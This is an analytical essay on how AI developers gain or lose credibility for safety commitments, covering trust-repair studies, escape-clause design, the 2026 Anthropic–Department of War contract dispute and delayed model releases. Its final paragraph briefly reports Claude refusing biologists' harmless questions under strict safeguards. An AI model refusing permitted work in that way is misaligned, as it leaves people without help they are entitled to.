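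Partisanship doesn't seem to protect leaders from audience costs, at least in foreign policy. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that these costs held across party lines and that a stated justification reduced them. If the same is true of companies, a developer can't count on its admirers to overlook a broken promise. The side that wants a concession can also make backing down easier. An experiment in *Untying Hands* (2022) found that audience costs fell when the opposing state reassured the leader's country, issued a counterthreat or framed the matter in terms of shared norms. A government that wants a developer to drop a restriction could likewise offer written assurances, so that giving way looks less like a defeat.

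Researchers disagree about why people disapprove of a president who breaks a commitment. Levy and colleagues asked respondents whether other countries would still believe American threats and promises, and found that doubts about this explained much of the lost approval, while judgements of the president's competence explained less. This supports the idea that people think breaking one commitment damages the credibility of future ones. But Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes another survey experiment, in which perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, much more than inconsistency did. Respondents who read that a president backed down don't know why he did it, so many conclude that he misjudged the situation. If so, earlier researchers mistook some of the penalty for poor judgement for a penalty for breaking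 one's word.

The disagreement matters for developers because a company can recover from the two charges in different ways.

### A mistake or a matter of integrity?

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of an interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with a rumour from her last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. For half the students, the rumour was that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and for the other half that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and promised that it would never happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

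An apology generally worked better than a denial when the applicant was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate misconduct. The difference showed up in the students' ratings of her honesty, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not show up clearly in their ratings of her competence or in a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

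Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret single acts. Most people believe that a skilled accountant can have a bad day, so one error proves little, while one brilliant piece of work is good evidence of skill because it is hard to fake. When judging honesty, they give more weight to the bad act. They expect a dishonest person to behave honestly when it benefits them or when somebody is watching, so honest acts prove little, but they assume that an honest person would never cheat. This is the same Bayesian calculation with more extreme numbers. If observers think keepers break promises only 1% of the time, one breach lowers their confidence that they are dealing with a keeper from 70% to 4%.

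A developer therefore has good reason to say that a commitment it dropped was badly designed, as Holden Karnofsky did with Anthropic's promise to pause. To tell a real mistake from a convenient excuse, outsiders can check, for example, whether the company had admitted the flaw before the commitment became expensive to keep.

It is harder for a developer to deny wrongdoing than it was for the applicant, because the developer's old policy is usually online. It can't deny that it changed the wording, so it denies that the change was a breach, as Google did over its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues let participants learn afterwards whether the applicant was guilty. When evidence of guilt emerged, she fared better if she had apologised than if she had denied it, since a false denial would have been a second offence. A developer that denies a breach runs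 the same risk if its internal records might later be published or used in court.

Studies of apologies by organisations have had mixed results. Researchers in crisis communication have generally regarded apology as a company's best strategy, but Fuoli and colleagues, in *Denial outperforms apology*, found that denial worked better. In an experiment with 368 people, *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* compared an apology for an ethical failure with an excuse and a refusal to accept blame. The apology repaired trust because people found it more credible than the alternatives, but it also confirmed that the organisation was to blame. No single statement reliably repairs a breach of integrity, which is roughly what the Bayesian example predicts. Apologising is easy, so observers learn little from it about whether the organisation will keep its next expensive promise.

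Being honest about weakening a commitment doesn't remove the credibility problem. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs (2020), in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, find that people can see a company as hypocritical either because they think it deceived them or merely because it behaved inconsistently, and that this affects how they think, feel and act towards it. A developer that openly announces a change and gives its reasons can largely avoid the charge of deception, but some people will still call it a hypocrite because it said one thing and did another.

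These experiments are better evidence of the fall in trust than of how long it lasts. Kim and colleagues questioned their students right after the interview, and deliberately studied people with little or no shared history. A company's regular customers or staff can also judge it by years of other experience. The claim that recovery is slow rests mainly on the reasoning about rare, expensive tests, and much less on observations of trust returning.

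### Promises that nobody remembers

Audience costs look weaker outside survey experiments. Survey respondents read about a commitment and its reversal within a few minutes, then answer a question about them. In real life, the promise may be years old, and people have many other things to pay attention to.

Historical crises suggest that the costs arise fairly rarely. Publics care about their country's reputation and honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat, and case studies have found no public that opposed a fight but punished its leader for not starting one. The public mostly seems to punish leaders for abandoning policies it wanted. For a developer, the size of *L* would then depend on who wanted the safeguard. A customer who found a filter annoying won't leave because the company removed it, even if removing it broke a promise.

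Corporate climate targets are a closer comparison. They are voluntary, public and often expensive, and companies announce them years before they fall due. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025), in *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes*, looked at about a thousand companies with targets that ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on theirs without disclosing the outcome. The researchers found no significant change in share prices, press coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after companies missed their targets. Yet announcing the targets had earned the companies more favourable coverage and better ratings.

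This weakens the case for relying on audience costs. It also limits the claim about lost belief, because an observer who never learns of a breach has no reason to change her mind. If one observer in ten notices, average confidence in the earlier example drops only from 70% to 66%, and the company can announce a target for 2030 to an audience that mostly believes it.

AI developers probably get away with less. Because there are only a few leading ones, reporters, rival companies and dedicated critics can compare successive versions of their policies line by line. The people who notice changes may also have more influence than a group of their size usually would, because they include researchers whom the companies want to hire and officials who write rules. But this attention goes mostly to famous promises, and even OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power went unmet for most of a year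 before outsiders heard about it. The climate study is a good guide to what happens to developers' less famous commitments, especially those with no set date for a check.

### Writing a commitment that can change

Developers write safety commitments before they know what their models can do, so some commitments will need to change. A developer can prepare for this by including an escape clause. Such clauses can weaken a promise and set off a chain reaction among rivals, but Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner make a case for them in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001).

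Governments that sign a trade agreement can't predict when a struggling domestic industry will demand protection. If the agreement allows no exceptions, a government under severe pressure will break it, and a cautious one may never sign. Rosendorff and Milner argue that both sides can do better with a clause that lets a government suspend its obligations temporarily, provided that using the clause costs something. The cost keeps governments from using the clause too freely, and paying it shows a government's partners that it intends to stay in the agreement.

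Using an escape clause should cost a developer more than keeping the commitment in an ordinary quarter, but less than breaking it. Suppose keeping the commitment costs 4 in an ordinary quarter and 14 in a bad one, and breaking it costs 10. Without an escape clause, the developer keeps the commitment in ordinary quarters and breaks it in the first bad one. If it can pay 7 to suspend the commitment, it will do so only in bad quarters and return to the commitment afterwards. It would use the clause every quarter if the price were 3, and never if the price were 12, because breaking the commitment would be cheaper, so the price has to be between 4 and 10.

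By this standard, developers' escape clauses have required too little or been too vague. OpenAI's requires the company only to announce that it is using the clause, and Anthropic's old one let the company decide how much to spend on arguing for regulation. A developer could instead commit in advance to paying a set sum to independent safety researchers, or to giving up the new model's revenue for a set number of weeks, if it uses the clause. It could also set a date for the suspended commitment to come back into force, which a rewritten policy does not have.

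The wording of the trigger also affects trust. Levy and colleagues suspect that people punished the broken threat more heavily partly because the president had said exactly what would trigger it, which was the attack continuing. His promise to stay out had no stated conditions, so readers may have understood it as "for now". They haven't tested this explanation, but if it is right, a precise trigger makes a commitment more credible in advance because everyone can recognise a breach. It also protects a developer that uses the clause properly. Suppose keepers would invoke a clearly stated exception 30% of the time and other developers 40%. An observer who was 70% confident that a developer was a keeper would still be 64% confident after seeing it use the exception, compared with 28% after an ordinary breach. This works only if outsiders can see whether the trigger has occurred. It is easier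 for them to check whether a rival has released a model without a safety report than whether "the risk landscape" has changed.

A notice period would separate the decision to weaken a rule from the release that the weaker rule permits, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require one. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, and activated the standard that same month. With 90 days' notice, the narrower version would have applied only from August 12, so Anthropic would have had to meet the wider version to activate the standard in May. Notice also gives employees and customers time to object or leave before the change affects them. A developer that has started to doubt a commitment could also mark it as under review. Doing so would have spared Anthropic much of the later complaint that people had relied on a promise its own staff were working to replace.

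The drawback is that 90 days' notice can amount to a promise to pause for 90 days, the kind of promise developers find hardest to keep. A promise of 30 days' notice would be more credible. A developer could also exempt changes that only strengthen its safeguards.

Approval by someone outside the company can help too, if that person sometimes says no. Suppose the earlier developer, which observers think is 70% likely to be a keeper, can't weaken a promise without a reviewer's consent. Keepers ask in 10% of cases, mostly with good reason, and the reviewer approves 90% of their requests. Other developers ask in 60% of cases, and the reviewer approves 30% of their requests. An observer who sees an approved change then lowers the estimated chance that the developer is a keeper from 70% to 54%. If the reviewer approves everything, the estimate falls to 28%, the same as with no reviewer. Outsiders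 can tell a selective reviewer from one who approves everything only if they hear about the refusals, so a developer that wants credit for outside approval should publish the requests its reviewers turned down.

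## How do people read a refusal and a concession under pressure?

In early 2026, the Department of War wanted every AI supplier's contract to let it use the supplier's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on February 26, and OpenAI reached an agreement containing the clause a day later. The terms are hard to judge, because Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions and OpenAI kept some controls that Anthropic had never had. But outsiders rarely see two developers answer the same demand in the same week, and many quickly decided that only one company had principles.

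### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department didn't treat these limits as a security problem when it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, or when it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this history as undisputed.

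In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

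Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy and some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models weren't good enough to run them, and he had offered to help the department improve them.

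Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it didn't, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on February 26 and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

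President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, Hegseth and Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models instead. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes the obvious suspicion that any protections Hegseth had given OpenAI were probably weaker, since he had just refused to give Anthropic these two.

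The department also kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never reached an agreement.

### What each company would have allowed

OpenAI published parts of its contract on February 28 and added stronger language on surveillance on March 2. It called the contract's protections stronger than those in any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. The table compares the restrictions Anthropic refused to drop with the contract terms reproduced in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

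| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's first terms | After OpenAI's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes | Same |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of such weapons where law or department policy requires a human | Same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
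| Enforcement | By contract only | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and has cleared staff involved | Same, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |

Anthropic's prohibition on weapons was stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, so by itself it prohibits little that wasn't already prohibited. The same clause requires the department to test any AI used in autonomous weapons, which suggests the department may use AI in them. OpenAI says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen the limits. But the published wording gives a date for only one of those laws and policies, the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

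OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use, so it depended on the department to obey the contract. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud on its own terms and can update the filters that check for violations. It argues that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That requirement is a real obstacle, but a weapon with a reliable data link might take instructions from a model elsewhere.

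Much depends on whether OpenAI could refuse a request that was lawful but crossed one of its stated red lines. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters, but the department can point to a clause allowing all lawful purposes. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, and they don't settle which position would prevail.

The amendment brought the companies much closer on surveillance. The first terms relied mainly on existing law, which Amodei thought inadequate. The amended terms specifically mention commercially acquired data, the example he had used two days before the first terms appeared. They still contain the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so the department might argue that incidental collection is allowed.

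Both companies therefore made concessions. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions over several months of private negotiation, and the public hardly noticed because it was focused on the two that remained. OpenAI accepted the general clause that Anthropic had refused, in return for more technical control than Anthropic had.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. There is a serious argument behind this accusation. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier imposes its own moral rules beyond what the law requires, commanders may not know until a crisis which tools they can use.

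Officials also doubted that Anthropic would stop at two exceptions. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander could reasonably see this as a veto, even if Anthropic saw it as flexibility. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the complaint to press reports about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department he did not object to that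 use.

These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic said the department was free to do so. But they justify much less of what the department did. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Even he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The uncertainty he describes doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

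The department's technical argument is also hard to reconcile with its OpenAI deal. Michael's memo recommending the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, but Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has installed it. OpenAI runs its own models and can change their filters at any time, so it has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic did. The department's choice of OpenAI makes more sense if it cared mainly about whether a supplier accepted the clause, or how publicly a supplier refused it, than if it worried mainly about a supplier's power to interfere.

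### Two designations and two courts

Courts have since disagreed about which of these it was. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had designated it under two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that any person will manipulate a product so that it fails.

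Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on March 26 while she considered the case under the first law. On August 27, she granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, which means she found no factual dispute that required a trial. The government had largely dropped its claim about secret access and was arguing instead that it had lost trust in the company. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that officials had tolerated the restrictions for two years and mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. She also thought the department's continued bargaining in March made little sense if it truly feared sabotage.

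The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. It found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

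Lin's judgment therefore removed one designation, but the other remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

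The outcome will affect how much observers can learn from the next developer's response to such a demand. If Lin is right about the government's motive, a developer that refuses quietly might lose only the contract. On the appeals court's reading, the refusal alone can lead to a designation. Anthropic argues in its petition that this reading exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, even a developer that cares deeply about its restrictions may give them up. Observers could then infer less about a developer's values from a concession and more from a refusal.

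### What happened to the apps

Many headlines reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% after OpenAI's deal. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, explains that it covers only the United States and compares Saturday, February 28, with the day before. Americans deleted the app nearly four times as often that Saturday as on Friday. Over the four days to March 3, they deleted it about three times as often as in the previous month. Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of deletions, so readers can't tell from the percentage what share of its users ChatGPT lost.

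Sensor Tower's other estimates for the United States give a fuller picture.

| Change from the previous day | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's downloads had risen on Friday, so by Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. Its daily users were down 2% from the previous week, but visits to its website were down 17%. Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on March 2 it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

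ChatGPT's mobile audience was about sixty times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%. A protest too small to do OpenAI much harm could therefore be very valuable to Anthropic.

The refusal wasn't the only reason Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on February 28. Claude had ranked 124th on January 28 and had made most of that climb by February 22, four days before Amodei's statement. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing memories from other chatbots. And because OpenAI published its terms on the same Saturday that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped, many of the people who deleted the app probably hadn't compared the contracts.

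### Staff, customers, investors and officials

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage people in the field from debating the technology's risks. These employees backed a competitor even though their own employers might profit from the dispute. But 38 is a tiny share of the industry's staff, and an employee could oppose the punishment without thinking OpenAI's contract was weak. Google's staff protested more directly against their company's classified deal in April but did not stop it.

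Business customers had more to lose. Over a hundred told Anthropic of what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, and many defence contractors considered leaving. They were responding to the government's threats and not necessarily judging the refusal, since a customer could admire Anthropic's position and still decide that Claude was too risky to buy. Amodei (2026) tried to reassure them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of customers.

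Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a mass departure, but Lin had blocked the government's measures before the quarter began. As the district court observed, growth after that point can't show what the measures would have done if they had stayed in force.

Investors contacted Anthropic with similar worries. A group including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief supporting the company, but several of these investors have social aims and don't represent the market. Other investors bought shares in Anthropic's November sale while the second designation was still in force. They evidently didn't think the dispute would ruin Anthropic, but their purchases can't show whether they approved of the refusal.

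OpenAI replaced Anthropic but told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked it to offer every AI laboratory the same contract terms. Altman called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. In an internal memo that leaked on March 4, Amodei called OpenAI's reported safeguards "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department had said about them as lies. Both chief executives had an interest in how people saw the deal, so the contract language is better evidence than either man's description of it.

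Officials disagreed among themselves. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael insisted after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. But by April, White House staff were discussing with Amodei how the government could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, part of Hegseth's own department, had begun deploying it. Former military secretaries and national security officials supported Anthropic in court. At the merits stage, the appeals court received fifteen outside briefs supporting the company and one, written by Thayer, supporting the government. Because people choose whether to file briefs, this count can't measure opinion in the government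 or the country.

### What the refusal revealed

A developer's promise to keep a restriction shows only that it thought the promise was worth making. Observers have to guess whether it will keep the restriction under pressure until it refuses a demand and accepts a known loss. They then know that it would rather take the loss than give in, at least for that restriction and a loss of that size.

The contract was only a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's roughly $4.7 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026. A company could give that up for many reasons. But Hegseth had also threatened to cut Anthropic off from the whole government and everyone affiliated with his department. Anthropic later told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2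 billion loss would equal more than 40% of its first-quarter revenue.

Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a high estimate. In February it may also have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat, because his two threats contradicted each other and, according to Amodei, the government had never applied the label to an American company. But even if Anthropic thought there was a 50% chance of losing $2 billion, the expected loss would have been $1 billion, five times the contract's maximum value.

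Government officials and people who worry about AI safety both concluded from Anthropic's refusal that it would probably keep a restriction when somebody powerful demanded that it give way. This makes Anthropic more credible to people who want limits on AI, but a less reliable supplier to a general who wants a tool that will always work. Swingle's warning about new red lines was a prediction that Anthropic would refuse again. The refusal therefore raised Anthropic's credibility with both groups, even though they wanted opposite things from it, and some of them punished it for this.

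### Was it good marketing?

A fair judgment of Anthropic's motives depends on what the company could have expected on February 26. The app figures seem to support the cynical view that it sacrificed a minor contract for the best publicity it had ever had, but Amodei didn't have those figures when he refused.

Businesses that pay according to use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue over the first half of the year. If their share was the same in the first quarter, everything else, including consumer subscriptions, brought in about $0.9 billion that quarter, which would amount to about $3.1 billion from March to December. To offset a $2 billion loss, Anthropic would have had to earn almost two-thirds more from these other sources for ten months. Claude's in-app revenue did rise by 60% over the Friday and Saturday, but that was only part of Anthropic's consumer income, and a sensible company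 would not have bet $2 billion on such a surge happening and lasting until the end of the year.

Anthropic might also have expected the refusal to help it recruit, or to attract businesses that want an independent supplier. These benefits make the marketing explanation more plausible, but nobody has published a good estimate of either. If Anthropic took the threats seriously, the benefits would have had to be very large to outweigh the threatened losses. The cynic's best reply is that Anthropic didn't take the threats seriously and expected a court to rescue it, as a judge did within a month.

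Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations is also hard to explain as a bid for public approval. It gave up most of its restrictions in private and repeatedly offered to help the department replace it. It was still exchanging drafts on March 4, when public support for it was near its peak and an agreement would have disappointed many new supporters. But Anthropic clearly didn't mind the public knowing its position. Amodei had published an essay about surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed them with the *New York Times* on February 12. Michael accused the company of using the talks for its "own public relations".

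Even if Anthropic refused partly for publicity, the refusal would still be some evidence that it keeps expensive promises. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is that kind of developer, and that such developers would refuse 90% of the time. If other developers would refuse only 20% of the time, the refusal raises the observer's estimate to 82%. If the prospect of publicity would raise that 20% to 50%, the estimate rises only to 64%.

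The motive matters more when an observer tries to predict how Anthropic will behave in other situations. A developer that refuses to concede because its customers are watching will probably refuse again the next time they are watching. But it may concede on an obscure rule, such as one about how many employees can read an internal risk report.

### Why OpenAI's concession is harder to read

A developer that refuses under pressure shows that it cared enough about the restriction to accept the consequences. People can infer much less from a concession. OpenAI may have signed because it had weak values, had different values or got a better bargain.

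OpenAI's haste suggests that it gave its red lines too little weight. The three it announced ruled out mass domestic surveillance, using AI to control autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, but it signed terms that left the limit on weapons largely to the department's own policy. Altman admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". OpenAI added the clause about purchased data only after people complained. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's changing explanations raised more doubt about how far it would go to please the government.

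Different values would explain OpenAI's decision without hypocrisy. OpenAI says the military needs strong AI models and that AI companies should work closely with the democratic process. A company that believes elected officials should decide the limits gives up little it cares about by accepting their clause. People who disagree can still criticise the contract, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence that OpenAI will abandon a principle it does hold.

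OpenAI presents the deal as a better bargain. It kept its filters, refused to put its models on devices outside the cloud and can end the contract if the department violates it. OpenAI could also have calculated that an outright refusal would send the work to a less scrupulous supplier. Its request that the department offer the same terms to others supports this explanation, since a company interested only in taking Anthropic's place would have had no reason to ask for that.

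The amendment is the best evidence for deciding between these explanations, but it is mixed. Within three days, OpenAI got the department to accept a restriction on domestic surveillance that covered data the department can legally buy. OpenAI could therefore probably have had better terms at the start by asking or waiting, which counts against the claim that the first contract was the best available. But the amendment also shows that OpenAI was willing to reopen a deal with a customer that had just punished a rival severely. Public criticism evidently affects what OpenAI does, which should make people somewhat more confident in the commitments it makes that the public can check.

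It would be more revealing if the department asked OpenAI for something lawful that crossed one of the company's red lines, such as using its models to direct a weapon for which department policy did not require human control. OpenAI would have to choose between its stated limit and the clause it had signed. Because the work is classified, the public might never learn about the request. A new agreement to serve the NSA might be easier to detect, and would show how much the exclusion in the March amendment had meant.

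### Holding one line and dropping another

On February 24, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause. Two days later, it refused to drop its restrictions on military use. These two decisions are hard to explain if credibility is a single quality that a company has or lacks.

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise, that stopping alone achieves little, also applied to refusing the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could buy from others, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours. If Anthropic had cared only about whether the military got an AI model under the broad clause, it would have had little reason to refuse. It must also have valued not supplying such a model itself, or the example its refusal would set. Amodei's statement supports the first explanation, since he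 wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangered soldiers and civilians.

The likely losses were also different. The refusal could cost Anthropic billions, but the company could still train new models and sell them to most of its customers. With a pause of several years, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. *K*, the cost of keeping a commitment, was therefore large but limited for the military restrictions and almost unlimited for the pause. The difference in *L*, the loss from breaking a commitment, probably mattered too. Giving in to Hegseth would have meant signing a document by a deadline that the press was watching, and everyone would have understood that the company had backed down. Anthropic could drop the promise to pause with a long explanation, before any model had triggered a pause.

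Hegseth's threat also gave Anthropic the chain store's reason to fight, to discourage later challengers. Wanting to avoid looking weak can be a reason to refuse even when the restriction itself has only modest value. Nobody had threatened Anthropic to make it rewrite its promise to pause, so that reason didn't apply there.

A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic used its refusal to hide the rewrite of its policy. There is little evidence for this. Staff had been discussing the new policy for over a year, and Hegseth, not Anthropic, set the deadline. But the dispute had been in the news since January, and Anthropic chose when to publish the new policy. Whatever Anthropic intended, the refusal drew attention away from the rewrite.

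The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep narrow restrictions on how customers use its models, especially when an outsider openly demands that the company drop them. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a profitable model while a rival released a similar one, because doing so would risk its competitive position and the company would decide largely in private.

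## Does delaying or withholding a model make a developer more credible?

When a developer delays or withholds a model, people can judge the developer by its actions as well as its promises. They still have to work out how much it lost by holding the model back, and whether a company that cared less about safety would have done the same.

CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals included a case study on language model releases. Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic brought Claude to market only in March 2023. CSET read this as a costly signal, because Anthropic had given up the chance to go first, and contrasted it with the rush that followed ChatGPT. But Anthropic could not have known in 2022 that the loss would look so large in hindsight, because nobody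 knew how many people would want a chatbot. Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's word for when the model was ready.

The comparison caused a dispute at OpenAI, where Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on the board. Sam Altman complained to her that it hurt OpenAI while US regulators were investigating the company, and senior leaders discussed removing her. The board fired Altman that November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days and Toner left. The dispute was only part of the background to his firing, but Altman evidently thought that a reputation for being less restrained than a rival could damage OpenAI.

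### Two models that customers had to wait for

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners who defend computer systems against attack. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed this among nine decisions he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

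The lost revenue is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second despite the delay, but it might have risen faster otherwise. The lost time is easier to estimate. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws in computer systems by October. If Anthropic's lead in that skill lasted about eight months, Mythos was not on general sale for half of that time.

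Anyone could see that Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos to the public, and its partners could confirm that the model existed and worked. Only the February date depends on Anthropic's own account.

A less cautious company might have delayed the release for part of that time anyway. If criminals had used Mythos in a major attack, the developer would have faced lawsuits and angry officials, whatever its values. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, since it later paid $5.0 billion in a single quarter for short-term capacity, and a new model needs less computing power when only a few partners can use it. These reasons could explain a delay of a few weeks more easily than one of four months. The Mythos delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, at least when the danger is as concrete as hacking.

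Amodei chose the nine examples himself, in reply to a critic, so they are not a fair sample of the company's decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also listed Anthropic's biological safeguards, which he said are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use their strictness to win customers. This sacrifice is much easier to check than the date on which a model was ready, because biologists can see when Claude refuses their harmless questions.

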